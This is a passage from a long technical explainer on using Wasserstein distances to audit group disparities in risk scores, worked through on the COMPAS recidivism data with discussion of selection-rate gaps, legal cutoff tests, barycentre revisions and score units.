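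The Kantorovich problem has a dual, a second optimisation problem that supplies lower bounds for the first. *Computational Optimal Transport* explains it with a shipping contract. An operator must move goods from warehouses to factories and knows the cost per unit of each route. A vendor offers to do the job for a collection price *f*_i per unit at warehouse *i* and a delivery price *g*_j per unit at factory *j*. If *f*_i + *g*_j never exceeds the cost of the route from *i* to *j*, the vendor's total bill is a lower bound on the cost of every shipping plan. The highest possible bill under this condition equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

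For W_1 on the COMPAS table, the optimal dual potentials are −*i* for source score *i* and *j* for target score *j*. They satisfy the dual constraint because their sum, *j* − *i*, is never more than |*i* − *j*|. The dual objective equals the target mean score minus the source mean score.

W_2 requires different prices. With the prices below, *f*_i + *g*_j equals the squared distance moved in each of the 19 nonzero cells of the coupling. A negative price means the vendor pays.

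| Score | Collection price (white) | Delivery price (Black) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −8 | 4 |
| 4 | −13 | 7 |
| 5 | −18 | 12 |
| 6 | −23 | 17 |
| 7 | −28 | 22 |
| 8 | −31 | 27 |
| 9 | −34 | 32 |
| 10 | −35 | 35 |

None of the 100 possible routes has a combined price above its squared move. For example, the route from 1 to 5 has a combined price of 12 and a squared move of 16. The average delivery price over Black defendants is 14.78 and the average collection price over white defendants is −11.32, so their sum is 3.46. This equals the coupling's average squared move, which proves that the coupling also attains the minimum for p = 2, so W_2 = 1.86.

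The difference in means can be smaller than W_1. White and Hispanic defendants' average scores differ by 0.25, but W_1 between the groups is 0.28. Hispanic defendants score lower over most of the scale, yet 16 of them scored 10, about four more than if they had received that score at the same rate as white defendants. Turning one group's distribution into the other's therefore means moving some scores up and others down. These moves partly cancel in the difference in means, while W_1 counts both. An optimal function for the dual problem folds the scale at 8, so that a 9 counts as 7 and a 10 counts as 6. The group averages on this folded scale differ by 0.28, which equals W_1.

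### More than one optimum at p = 1

The monotone coupling is often not the only optimal one for W_1. The proof above used only the fact that no one moves down, so any coupling of white with Black defendants that has this property also attains the minimum of 1.64.

One such coupling keeps as many people as possible, 75.5 percent, at their original score and moves the other 24.5 percent up by 6.7 points on average. The monotone coupling moves 86 percent of people, none of them by more than three points. Both give the same W_1, so its value alone cannot distinguish a small shift for nearly everyone from a large one for a quarter of the group. With *p* = 2 the couplings give different results, because the root mean square move is at least 3.3 points for the first coupling and 1.86 for the monotone one.

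*Markov Kernels in Optimal Transport via Extending c-Cyclic Monotonicity* (2022) gives the general rule that the monotone coupling is the only optimum if the cost is a strictly convex function of the change in score, as it is for *p* above 1. If the function is convex but not strictly so, as with *p* = 1, the monotone coupling is still optimal, but other couplings may be too. For discrete scores, *Limit Laws for Empirical Optimal Solutions in Stochastic Linear Programs* (2020) proves uniqueness under a strict Monge condition, meaning that uncrossing a pair always lowers the total cost, whereas with *p* = 1 it may leave the cost unchanged.

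Auditors usually report the monotone coupling for W_1 as well, a reasonable convention because this coupling is optimal for every *p* of 1 or more. *On a solution to the Monge transport problem on the real line* (2019) selects a single optimum differently, by solving the problem for powers below 1 and letting the power rise to 1. Below 1, one long move adds less to the total being minimized than two shorter moves that cover the same distance, so people stay put wherever the two distributions overlap. On the COMPAS table, this method would give a coupling that leaves 75.5 percent of people in place.

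### Computing the distance

For a single score, most of the work is sorting, which takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* people. Matching the sorted scores then takes a single pass. A ten-point score doesn't require sorting, because the distance can be calculated from the ten counts for each group.

Comparisons in several dimensions are harder because people no longer have a natural order. An auditor may want to compare all three COMPAS scores at once, or the data that go into the tool. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) adjusts the joint distributions of several variables for Black and white offenders by transport, using data on 300,000 people at arraignment.

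One option is to solve the linear programme directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, did this with the Python Optimal Transport library to audit the fairness of outcomes that are lists of probabilities, one for each possible label. They built a table of costs for every pair of people, with a separate row or column for each person. The same table would have 6.7 million cells for the COMPAS defendants and ten billion for two groups of 100,000 people. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* gives the running time of standard solvers as *n*³ log *n*.

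Entropic regularisation is faster but approximate. It adds a penalty that favours spread-out couplings, which allows the Sinkhorn algorithm to find the coupling by rescaling the rows to their correct totals, then the columns, and repeating until both are right. The running time grows with *n*² divided by the permitted error. Because the penalty makes every cell positive, the coupling matches some people with different scores even when the two groups have identical score distributions, so its transport cost is not zero. An auditor testing for independence this way has to correct for this nonzero cost or keep the penalty very small.

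Slicing avoids the large table. It projects the data onto many lines, computes the one-dimensional distance along each, averages the *p*-th powers of these distances, and takes the *p*-th root. The result is a different distance, never larger than W_p, so it is not comparable with a W_p from another study.

Memory can also be a problem when scores arrive continuously or sit in several organisations' databases. Basu and Chanda's algorithm sorts incoming scores into narrow buckets and keeps counters for only some of them. When a score falls in a bucket without a counter and none is free, the algorithm lowers all the counters by their median value, which frees the counters of the rarer buckets. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about √*n* counters for an error that shrinks like 1/√*n*, so ten million scores would take a few thousand counters. Sites can each keep a summary and merge them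 later without sharing individual scores.

The guarantee for W_p assumes that the CDF has no jumps or flat stretches, so it doesn't cover distributions with atoms, such as those of the COMPAS deciles. The deciles don't need the algorithm, because ten counters per group record their distribution exactly and sites can merge the counters by addition. The algorithm is more useful for finely graded scores, such as a lender's estimated probabilities of default.

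### The Gaussian shortcut

Another shortcut replaces each group's distribution with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that has the same mean and spread. For a single score, with means *m*_1 and *m*_2 and standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, the distance then has a simple formula:

W_2² ≈ (*m*_1 − *m*_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)²

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, compared the Gaussian formula for W_2 with the exact calculation in an audit of language models. They put 5,760 questions about transport to four models, varying the age, gender, race and location of the person asking. Two other models rated each answer from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, such as caution and practical usefulness. Rafe and Das report that the Gaussian formula understated W_2 between the ratings for different groups by about 47 percent.

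That percentage applies to the squared distance. For one model's answers on congestion pricing, the formula gives W_2 as 1.825, while the exact calculation gives 2.204. The formula's result is 17 percent too low, or 31 percent after squaring, and their table reports the latter. For W_2 itself, the average shortfall across the audit is about 27 percent (1.25 against 1.70).

The formula falls short because it assumes an unrealistically good match between the groups. For any coupling, the average squared move is

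(*m*_1 − *m*_2)² + σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2

where ρ is the correlation between matched scores. Setting ρ to 1 gives the Gaussian formula. A correlation of 1 is possible only if one group's scores are a stretched or shifted copy of the other's, which is true of any two bell curves but rarely of scores with a few fixed levels. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the formula can never overstate W_2. On the COMPAS table the best achievable correlation is 0.95, because white defendants pile up at the bottom of the scale and Black defendants do not. The formula gives 1.66 instead of 1.86, a shortfall of 11 percent.

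The larger gap in Rafe and Das's audit probably comes from small samples as well as the five rating levels. Each distribution contained 30 rated answers, spread over eight dimensions. Two samples that small lie well apart even when they come from the same distribution, which inflates the exact distance more than it inflates a formula based on means and covariances. Rafe and Das use the exact distances for all their rankings and use the formula only to separate differences in average ratings from differences in spread. For a single risk score, the formula saves almost no computation, since the exact distance only requires sorting each group's scores once.

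## What the distance says about decisions at each cutoff

A W_1 of 1.64 deciles measures how far scores move, and we can link that distance to decisions by counting the cutoffs each move crosses. Someone who moves from a score of 2 to 4 goes from low risk to high risk if the cutoff is 2 or 3, but not at any other cutoff. On a scale of whole numbers, the number of cutoffs crossed always equals the length of the move.

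### The area between two CDFs

The average move in a coupling therefore equals the share of people who cross the cutoff at 1, plus the share who cross the cutoff at 2, and so on.

At any cutoff *c*, the share of people at or below it has to change from F_1(*c*) to F_2(*c*). At least |F_1(*c*) − F_2(*c*)| of them must therefore cross it, whatever the coupling. The monotone coupling needs no more than this, because everyone who crosses a given cutoff goes the same way. If one person moved up past *c* and another moved down past it, the two would change places, and the monotone coupling keeps people in order. It follows that

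W_1 = Σ_c |F_1(*c*) − F_2(*c*)|

For continuous scores the sum becomes an integral:

W_1 = ∫ |F_1(*t*) − F_2(*t*)| d*t*

This is the area between the two CDFs. The quantile formula computes the same area from horizontal slices at each share *u* instead of vertical slices at each score.

At each cutoff *c*, |F_1(*c*) − F_2(*c*)| is also the difference between the groups' high-risk shares, called the selection-rate gap. W_1 is therefore the selection-rate gap summed over all cutoffs. Jiang and colleagues prove this for scores with densities, but the counting argument also works when many people share a score, as with the COMPAS deciles.

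### The gap curve on COMPAS

The gap at each cutoff, listed or plotted in order, is the gap curve:

| Cutoff | Black defendants above | White defendants above | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 71.2% | 17.3 |
| 2 | 77.6% | 56.0% | 21.6 |
| 3 | 68.2% | 44.7% | 23.6 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 |
| 5 | 47.4% | 23.6% | 23.8 |
| 6 | 37.4% | 16.0% | 21.4 |
| 7 | 26.6% | 10.6% | 16.0 |
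| 8 | 17.1% | 6.0% | 11.1 |
| 9 | 7.1% | 2.4% | 4.8 |

The gaps add up to 164 percentage points, which matches the W_1 of 1.64. They average 18.2 percentage points, and the largest is 24.5 points, at the cutoff of 4 that ProPublica used. The average is taken over nine gaps because ten scores have only nine cutoffs between them.

In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) propose this average as a measure of group disparity. They define it as W_1 divided by the length of the scale and interpret it as the expected gap at a cutoff picked at random.

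Courts don't pick cutoffs at random, but the same figure applies when consequences rise steadily with the score. If a judge detained nobody who scores 1, a ninth of those who score 2, two ninths of those who score 3, and so on up to everyone who scores 10, the share of Black defendants detained would be 18.2 percentage points higher than the share of white defendants. This is because each person's chance of detention equals the share of the nine cutoffs that lie below their score. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* proves more generally that, among rules that raise or lower the chance of detention by at most a ninth per point, the largest possible gap between two groups is W_1 divided by nine.

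### Decisions that would change

Jiang and colleagues also interpret W_1 in terms of changed classifications. If the white defendants' scores were moved along the monotone coupling to match the Black defendants' distribution, and a court then picked one of the nine cutoffs at random, the expected share of white defendants whose classification would change is 18.2 percent.

At a cutoff of 4, the coupling moves 24.5 percent of white defendants from low risk to high risk. These defendants have scores of 2, 3 or 4 and are matched to scores of 5 or more among Black defendants. No other way of aligning the two distributions would change fewer classifications at this or any other cutoff.

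Jiang and colleagues use this result to choose a common distribution for both groups. They choose the one that changes the fewest decisions on average, weighting each group by its size. With only two groups, this is the larger group's own distribution. For the COMPAS defendants, raising the white scores to match the Black ones would change 7.3 percent of all decisions at a random cutoff, while lowering the Black scores to match the white ones would change 11.0 percent. The criterion therefore favours raising the white scores, which classifies more people as high risk, because it counts changed decisions regardless of whether they help or harm anyone.

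### What W_1 adds to a difference in means

The signed gaps between the groups' shares above each cutoff add up to the difference between their average scores. W_1 therefore equals the size of that difference when the same group has the higher share above every cutoff, meaning the CDFs never cross.

On COMPAS, the two groups' cumulative score distributions don't cross, so W_1 is just the difference between their average scores, 1.64. The gap curve adds the size of the gap at each cutoff, which an auditor can't work out from the averages because many different sets of gaps could produce the same difference.

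When the CDFs cross, W_1 can be large even if the averages are equal. *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, a blog post by the audit vendor Holistic AI, describes a hypothetical hiring tool that scores men at about 50 and women at about either 25 or 75. If half the women are at each score, both groups average 50. At any cutoff between 25 and 50, all the men and half the women pass. Between 50 and 75, half the women and none of the men pass. The pass rates differ by 50 percentage points across a 50-point range of cutoffs, so W_1 is 25. An employer who wants the top fifth of candidates would hire almost only women.

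*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* keeps track of the direction by splitting W_1 into two parts. The auditor first states whether high or low scores are favourable. One part then sums the gaps at cutoffs where the first group does better, and the other sums the gaps where the second group does better:

W_1 = (part favouring group 1) + (part favouring group 2)

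difference in means = (part favouring group 1) − (part favouring group 2)

A low COMPAS score is favourable, so the whole distance of 1.64 favours white defendants. Between white and Hispanic defendants, the cutoffs from 1 to 7 contribute 0.264 to the distance in favour of Hispanic defendants, and the cutoffs at 8 and 9 contribute 0.012 in favour of white defendants.

The direction of a gap can change when a developer revises a model. Becker and colleagues trained two models on data about 1,000 German borrowers, one with the borrower's sex as an input and one without. They compared men and women who turned out to be good risks, and weighted each cutoff by how many people scored near it. In the first model, the average gap was 8.3 percentage points, and 99 percent of it disadvantaged women. Without sex as an input, the average gap was 4.8 points, and 93 percent of it favoured women. The second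 gap was well within what chance could produce, so the data do not show that the revised model disadvantages men. But an auditor who saw only the two averages would have missed the possible reversal.

### Blue College

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues built an example in which the usual comparison of selection rates shows no difference between two groups. The fictitious Blue College takes applicants from two schools. Every applicant from School A, an expensive private school, has a 25 percent chance of admission. From School B, a public school, the college admits everyone with grades in the top quarter of the class and rejects the rest. Both schools have an admission rate of 25 percent, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1.

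The chances of admission are nonetheless distributed very differently. If each applicant's chance is treated as a score between 0 and 1, every applicant to School A scores 0.25, while a quarter of applicants to School B score 1 and the rest score 0. Turning School A's distribution into School B's moves a quarter of the applicants up by 0.75 and three quarters down by 0.25, so W_1 = 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375.

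For a general admission rate *r*, the gap is 1 − *r* at every cutoff below *r* and *r* at every cutoff above it. The area is

W_1 = *r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*r*(1 − *r*)

The first term favours School A and the second favours School B. The two terms are always equal, so the difference in means is zero.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues simulated several years of admissions at rates of 10, 25 and 50 percent. The selection ratio could look fair or unfair in a single year but settled at 1 over time, while the Wasserstein distance continued to show a difference. The distance was smaller at lower admission rates, as the formula predicts (0.18, 0.375 and 0.5).

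They define their distance as W_2 between pairs of probabilities, one for rejection and one for admission, rather than the W_1 computed here. When the chance of admission rises, the chance of rejection falls by the same amount, so each move is √2 times as long as on the single scale. At *r* = 0.25 this W_2 is 0.61. The cost table in their paper contains plain distances where W_2 needs squared ones, so a program that used it as written would return 0.53.

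The example also depends on knowing each applicant's chance of admission. An admissions file normally records only who got in, and the distance between the groups' yes-or-no outcomes is zero, as is the difference in their selection rates. An auditor would have to estimate the chances from grades and other data to find the disparity.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues consider the policy clearly unfair to the bottom three quarters of School B. The distance alone cannot support that judgment, because its two parts are equal. One could just as well call the policy unfair to School A's best students, who face a lottery while School B's best students are certain of a place.

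### Other distances between score distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap on the gap curve. The total variation distance is the smallest share of one group whose scores would have to change for the two groups' score distributions to match. It is also the largest gap that any rule based on the score could produce, including odd ones such as detaining only people who score 3 or 7.

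Neither takes account of how far people move. Compare a pair of groups in which everyone scores 4 or everyone scores 5 with a pair in which everyone scores 1 or everyone scores 10:

| Groups compared | W_1 | Average gap | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 4, all at 5 | 1 | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All at 1, all at 10 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly over odd scores, over even scores | 1 | 11.1% | 20% | 100% |
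| White and Black defendants (COMPAS) | 1.64 | 18.2% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

The first two pairs have the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the same total variation distance, although the groups differ at one cutoff in the first pair and at all nine in the second. In the third pair, each score in one group is one point higher than its counterpart in the other. No score occurs in both groups, so total variation is at its maximum, but the gap between the groups is at most 20 percentage points at any cutoff.

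On COMPAS, the two distances agree because white defendants have the larger share at every score up to 4 and the smaller share at every score from 5 up. So no rule based only on the decile score could produce a larger gap than a cutoff of 4 does.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* prefers W_1 because it changes gradually. If everyone in one group earns the same income and everyone in the other earns a tiny amount more, a measure of income inequality should be close to zero. W_1 is close to zero here, but the other two distances are at their maximum. This is a good reason to prefer W_1 when the score itself matters, as income does. The reason is weaker when someone applies a cutoff, because a tiny difference that straddles the cutoff puts the two groups on opposite sides of it.

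### Legal tests at a single cutoff

American employment law has mostly compared selection rates at one cutoff. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate counts as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The rule's future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for practices with a disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive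 parts of the guidelines, and by October 2026 it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the planned effective date is January 2027 and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

The 80 percent rule covers hiring and promotion, not bail, but the same calculation works on any score. If a low COMPAS score counts as being selected, the ratio of Black to white selection rates rises from 0.40 at a cutoff of 1 to 0.95 at a cutoff of 9. The ratio fails the test at cutoffs from 1 to 6 and passes from 7 upwards.

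Gaps and ratios can rank the disparity at different cutoffs differently. The gaps at cutoffs of 1 and 7 are similar, at 17.3 and 16.0 points, but the ratios are 0.40 and 0.82. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares low-risk or high-risk shares. At a cutoff of 9, the gap is 4.8 points and the ratio of low-risk shares is close to 1, but Black defendants are three times as likely as white defendants to be classified as high risk. Readers can calculate either measure if the auditor publishes both groups' rates.

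The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits of hiring tools. For tools that give scores, New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio, for which the rule sets no minimum.

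The city first proposed comparing average scores. It held a hearing in November 2022 and published a second version that December, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Holistic AI attributes the switch to the median to concerns raised at the hearing.

The change barely helps in the vendor's example, where the sample median is about 50. Roughly half of each sex scores above it, so the impact ratio is close to 1 even though W_1 is 25. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the rule, shows that using the median amounts to fixing the whole sample's pass rate at 50 percent and comparing groups at that point. It argues that one threshold cannot detect all differences between distributions, and proposes a measure that covers every threshold.

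On the COMPAS table, the median rule happens to fall near the peak of the gap curve. The median score of the two groups together is 4, so scoring above the median means scoring 5 or more. But hiring tools treat high scores as good, and reversing the COMPAS scale to match changes the result. The 580 defendants tied at the median still don't count as above it, so only those with original scores of 1 to 3 pass. The impact ratio is then 0.57, but it would be 0.63 if the tied defendants passed, because coarse scores can leave many people tied at the median.

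Published audits under the New York law provide little evidence of how common such gaps are. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so those with worse results may not have published an audit.

### When only one cutoff matters

One argument for testing a single cutoff is that gaps at other cutoffs don't affect decisions. If a court classifies everyone who scores 5 or more as high risk, the gap at a cutoff of 9 doesn't change who is detained or released, and including it in an average only obscures the gap at 5. On COMPAS, the average gap of 18.2 points is a quarter smaller than the gap at a cutoff of 4 and nearly four times the gap at a cutoff of 9. In the example where everyone in one group scores 4 and everyone in the other scores 5, the average gap is 11 points, although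 a cutoff of 5 classifies all of one group and none of the other as high risk.

This objection is right whenever the auditor knows the cutoff. The auditor can address it by publishing the whole gap curve, with its signs and both groups' rates, and marking the cutoffs in use. For a ten-point score, this takes a nine-row table. Northpointe's bands put cutoffs at 4 and 7, where the gaps are 24.5 and 16.0 percentage points.

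W_1 is more useful when the cutoff is unknown or varies. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, written at the American lender Discover, explains that financial institutions check a model for bias before anyone has chosen a cutoff. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, also mention tools such as COMPAS, whose developer does not choose the cutoff, and lenders who use a score to set a price and never apply a cutoff.

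A small W_1 also limits the gap at an unknown cutoff. When scores are whole numbers, W_1 is the sum of the gaps at all cutoffs, so a W_1 of 0.05 rules out any single gap above 5 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for probability scores. If W_1 is 0.02, the gap can exceed 20 percentage points on at most a tenth of the scale, but a lender's cutoff may lie in that tenth.

Becker and colleagues advise against declaring a model fair or unfair by a fixed threshold on the average gap. On COMPAS, the average gap would meet a limit of 20 percentage points, but the gap would exceed that limit at five of the nine cutoffs, including the one between low and medium risk.

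## How the order p and the score's units change the result

Raising *p* gives long moves more weight. Suppose that matching one pair of groups requires moving everyone's score by one point, while matching a second pair requires moving one person in nine by nine points and leaving the rest unchanged. W_1 is 1 for both pairs. W_2 and W_3 are also 1 for the first pair, but for the second they are 3 and about 4.3.

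Becker and colleagues prove that W_p never falls as *p* rises. It stays level only when everyone moves the same distance, and for very large *p* it approaches the longest move in the monotone coupling. On the COMPAS table, 12.9 percent of people make a move of three points, and their part in the total grows quickly:

| *p* | W_p in deciles | Share of the total cost from three-point moves |
|---|---|---|
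| 1 | 1.64 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.86 | 34% |
| 4 | 2.09 | 55% |
| No limit | 3 | 100% |

A higher *p* penalises long moves, which is not the same as penalising a large gap at one cutoff. In the earlier pair, where everyone in one group scores 4 and everyone in the other scores 5, W_p is 1 for every *p*, even though the gap at a cutoff of 4 is 100 percentage points. To penalise large gaps, an auditor can square the gap at each cutoff before adding them up. The total is 1 for this pair and 0.34 for the COMPAS groups, whereas W_2 is larger for the COMPAS groups (1.86 against 1). Becker and colleagues point out that such a sum is no longer a Wasserstein distance. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) call it Cramér's distance in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*.

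In practice *p* is usually 1 or 2, as Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) note in *findr*, where they choose 1 for their credit-risk models. W_1 is the better default for auditing decisions because only W_1 equals the sum of the selection-rate gaps. W_2 is more useful to someone who plans to change the scores.

### The least revision that equalises two groups

There are many ways to give two groups the same score distribution, and that distribution doesn't have to be one that either group has now. The Wasserstein barycentre is the common distribution that requires the smallest mean squared change in scores across both groups.

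For two groups it has a simple form. Let *w* be the first group's share of the combined population and 1 − *w* the second group's. The cheapest way for a group to reach any target is in order of rank, so choosing a target means choosing one new score *z* for each rank *u*. The mean squared revision at that rank is

*w*(Q_1(*u*) − *z*)² + (1 − *w*)(Q_2(*u*) − *z*)²

This is smallest when *z* is the weighted average *w*Q_1(*u*) + (1 − *w*)Q_2(*u*). If the two old scores were *d* points apart, the person in the first group moves (1 − *w*)*d* and the person in the second moves *wd*. The revision is then

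*w*(1 − *w*)²*d*² + (1 − *w*)*w*²*d*² = *w*(1 − *w*)*d*²

The average of *d*² over all ranks is W_2², so

least mean squared revision = *w*(1 − *w*)W_2²

White defendants make up 39.8 percent of the two COMPAS groups. The smallest possible mean squared revision is therefore 0.398 × 0.602 × 3.46, or about 0.83 squared deciles, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.91 deciles. White defendants' scores would rise by 0.99 deciles on average, and Black defendants' scores would fall by 0.65. The smaller group's scores move further because revising them affects fewer people.

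The overall average score stays at 4.62. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) show in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* that the barycentre always preserves the average, which they value for practical reasons. For example, a company that equalises men's and women's pay this way keeps the same total wage bill.

With *p* = 1, the best target is the larger group's own distribution, so only the smaller group's scores change. Jiang and colleagues' criterion of changing the fewest decisions gives the same target. On COMPAS, the mean squared revision would be 1.38 with this target, compared with 0.83 with the barycentre.

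Zehlike and colleagues choose *p* = 2 partly because the barycentre doesn't impose one group's distribution on the others. They also argue that a score far from the truth is almost useless to a decision-maker, so a penalty that grows faster than the error is realistic. That seems plausible for a lender but is harder to apply to a court, where a one-point revision that crosses the cutoff matters more than a three-point revision that doesn't.

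A decision-maker can also move scores only part of the way to the barycentre. Zehlike and colleagues move each score a fraction θ of the distance, which leaves the groups (1 − θ)W_2 apart and makes the mean squared revision θ² times that of a full move. Moving COMPAS scores halfway would cut W_2 from 1.86 to 0.93, with a mean squared revision of about 0.21 squared deciles, a quarter of that for a full move. Hu and colleagues suggest using such partial moves to phase in a change over several periods.

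### When the revision equals lost accuracy

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the least revision is also the accuracy that a predictor loses when it has to satisfy independence. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The original scores are the true expected outcomes, given everything known about a person, including their group.
- Accuracy means mean squared error.
- The new rule may use a person's group.
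- Each group's scores have a density, and so no atoms.

The result depends mostly on the first two assumptions. Any rule's mean squared error is the sum of an unavoidable part, due to chance in the outcomes, and the mean squared difference between the rule's predictions and the true expected outcomes. Only the second part depends on the rule, and minimizing it under independence is the barycentre problem.

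*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) splits the total loss into these two parts, and an earlier example shows their relative size. In one of two equally large groups, true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, the share of people with a risk of at most *s* is *s*². Even predictions that match every person's exact risk have a mean squared error of 1/6, because the outcomes are yes or no. W_2² between the groups is 1/30, and requiring independence adds a quarter of that, 1/120, to the error. This raises it from 0.167 to 0.175, an increase of 5 percent.

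The 0.83 on COMPAS measures how far the scores would have to change, not how well the new scores would predict arrests, because deciles are ranks rather than expected outcomes. The third assumption is a problem in lending. Franks and Miroshnikov, who work at the lender Discover, explain that American law bars lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions. A lender therefore can't apply the barycentre rule, and any rule that achieves independence without using group membership will be at least as inaccurate as that one.

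COMPAS also breaks the fourth assumption because its scores have atoms, so the revision has to randomise to reach the barycentre. Of the white defendants who scored 1, 40 percent, chosen at random, would keep that score, 38 percent would get 1.60 and 22 percent would get 2.20. A Black defendant who scored 3 would get 2.20 with a probability of 68 percent and 2.60 otherwise. The revision could avoid fractions of a decile with only a slightly larger squared change (0.89 squared deciles) by using the best common distribution on whole scores, but it would still have to randomise.

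*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states the general result as an inequality in which the barycentre cost is a lower bound on the lost accuracy, with equality when scores have densities. Without densities, the difference can be very large. Suppose a court required defendants of the same group with the same decile to get the same new score. No share strictly between 0 and 1 can occur in both COMPAS groups, so the distributions would be exactly equal only if all 5,278 defendants got one score. The best single score is the average, 4.62, which gives a mean squared revision of 8.07, nearly ten times the barycentre's. Accepting a small difference between the groups would reduce the revision, and most people would prefer that to assigning scores by lottery.

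### Probabilities and log-odds

Every figure so far depends on the unit in which the tool reports its scores. Many tools could report risk either as a probability *r* or as log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). Logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, calculates the log-odds first and then converts them. The conversion never changes anyone's rank, but it does change distances. In the two comparisons below, everyone in a group has the same risk:

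| | Group A | Group B | Distance in probability | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Second comparison | 1% | 5% | 0.04 | 1.65 |

When scores are probabilities, the groups in the first comparison are two and a half times as far apart as those in the second, but when scores are log-odds, they are only a quarter as far apart. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large proportional change in risk.

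The barycentre also depends on the score's unit. If the groups at 1 and 5 percent are equally large, the barycentre is 3 percent when we average probabilities and 2.3 percent when we average log-odds. With *p* = 1 and groups of unequal size, the unit doesn't affect the barycentre, because everyone moves to the larger group's score on either scale.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues chose to measure the distance between groups on the predicted probability of default, although their model adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale.

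How a score is used sometimes determines which unit to choose. In insurance, the basic premium is the expected loss, so if every claim costs the same, the premium is proportional to the probability of a claim. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) studies 12,437 motor policies in which men had an 8.94 percent chance of a claim in a year and women 8.20 percent. If each claim cost €2,000, their basic premiums would differ by about €15 a year. Probability is the better unit for this use because a distance in probability converts directly into money, unlike a distance in log-odds.

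The gender-neutral premiums use the barycentre of the probabilities, which keeps the insurer's total income the same. The size of the correction depends heavily on the model. If a man and a woman both start with a predicted risk of 10 percent, logistic regression puts the man at 9.8 percent and the woman at 10.4 percent after correction. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, puts them at 8.9 and 12.8 percent.

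### Is a decile an equal step of risk?

W_1 on the COMPAS scale counts a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 9 to 10, but the two steps may not represent the same increase in risk. The scores are called deciles, but they do not each cover a tenth of the Black and white defendants; 18.4 percent scored 1 and 5.2 percent scored 10.

Rearrest rates give a rough estimate of how much risk one step in the score represents. With the two groups combined, about 32 percent of defendants who scored 1 to 4 were arrested again within two years, compared with 63 percent of those who scored 5 or more. The average scores in the two bands are 2.3 and 7.2, so one decile corresponds to about 6.4 percentage points of rearrest risk on average. Individual steps may represent more or less than that, so an auditor with the case file should calculate the rearrest rate at each score.

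Those rates could replace the deciles. Each score would become the share of people with that score who were arrested again, and the distance would be in percentage points of risk, which is easier to understand than a distance in deciles. But for a calibrated tool, this distance adds little to the base rates. If each score has the same rearrest rate in both groups, a group's average on the new scale is its base rate. If the rates also rise with the score, the monotone coupling still moves everyone up or leaves them in place, so W_1 equals the difference in base rates. On COMPAS that would be 52.3 − 39.1 = 13.2 percentage points.

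An auditor could have found that number without looking at any scores. It would also include any bias in policing, because the unit comes from arrests. Deciles are a coarser scale, but they describe what the judge sees.

### Raw scores or ranks

Researchers disagree about whether a distance should depend on the score's unit. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* requires the distance to change when the scale is stretched. It compares risk scores to incomes, for which social studies often report the difference between men's and women's medians. A measure based only on ranks would give the same gap whether women earned slightly less or far less, as long as the order of earners stayed the same.

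A companion paper, *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021), adds a technical reason. Common measures of predictive performance, such as squared error, also depend on the score values. A developer who weighs performance against disparity needs both measures to respond to the same changes in the scores.

Becker and colleagues, by contrast, think the measured disparity should stay the same when a lender switches from probabilities to log-odds, because the lender will normally convert its cutoff as well and make the same decisions. They also worry that a vendor could make the disparity look smaller by stretching the parts of the scale where the gap is small and squeezing the parts where it is large.

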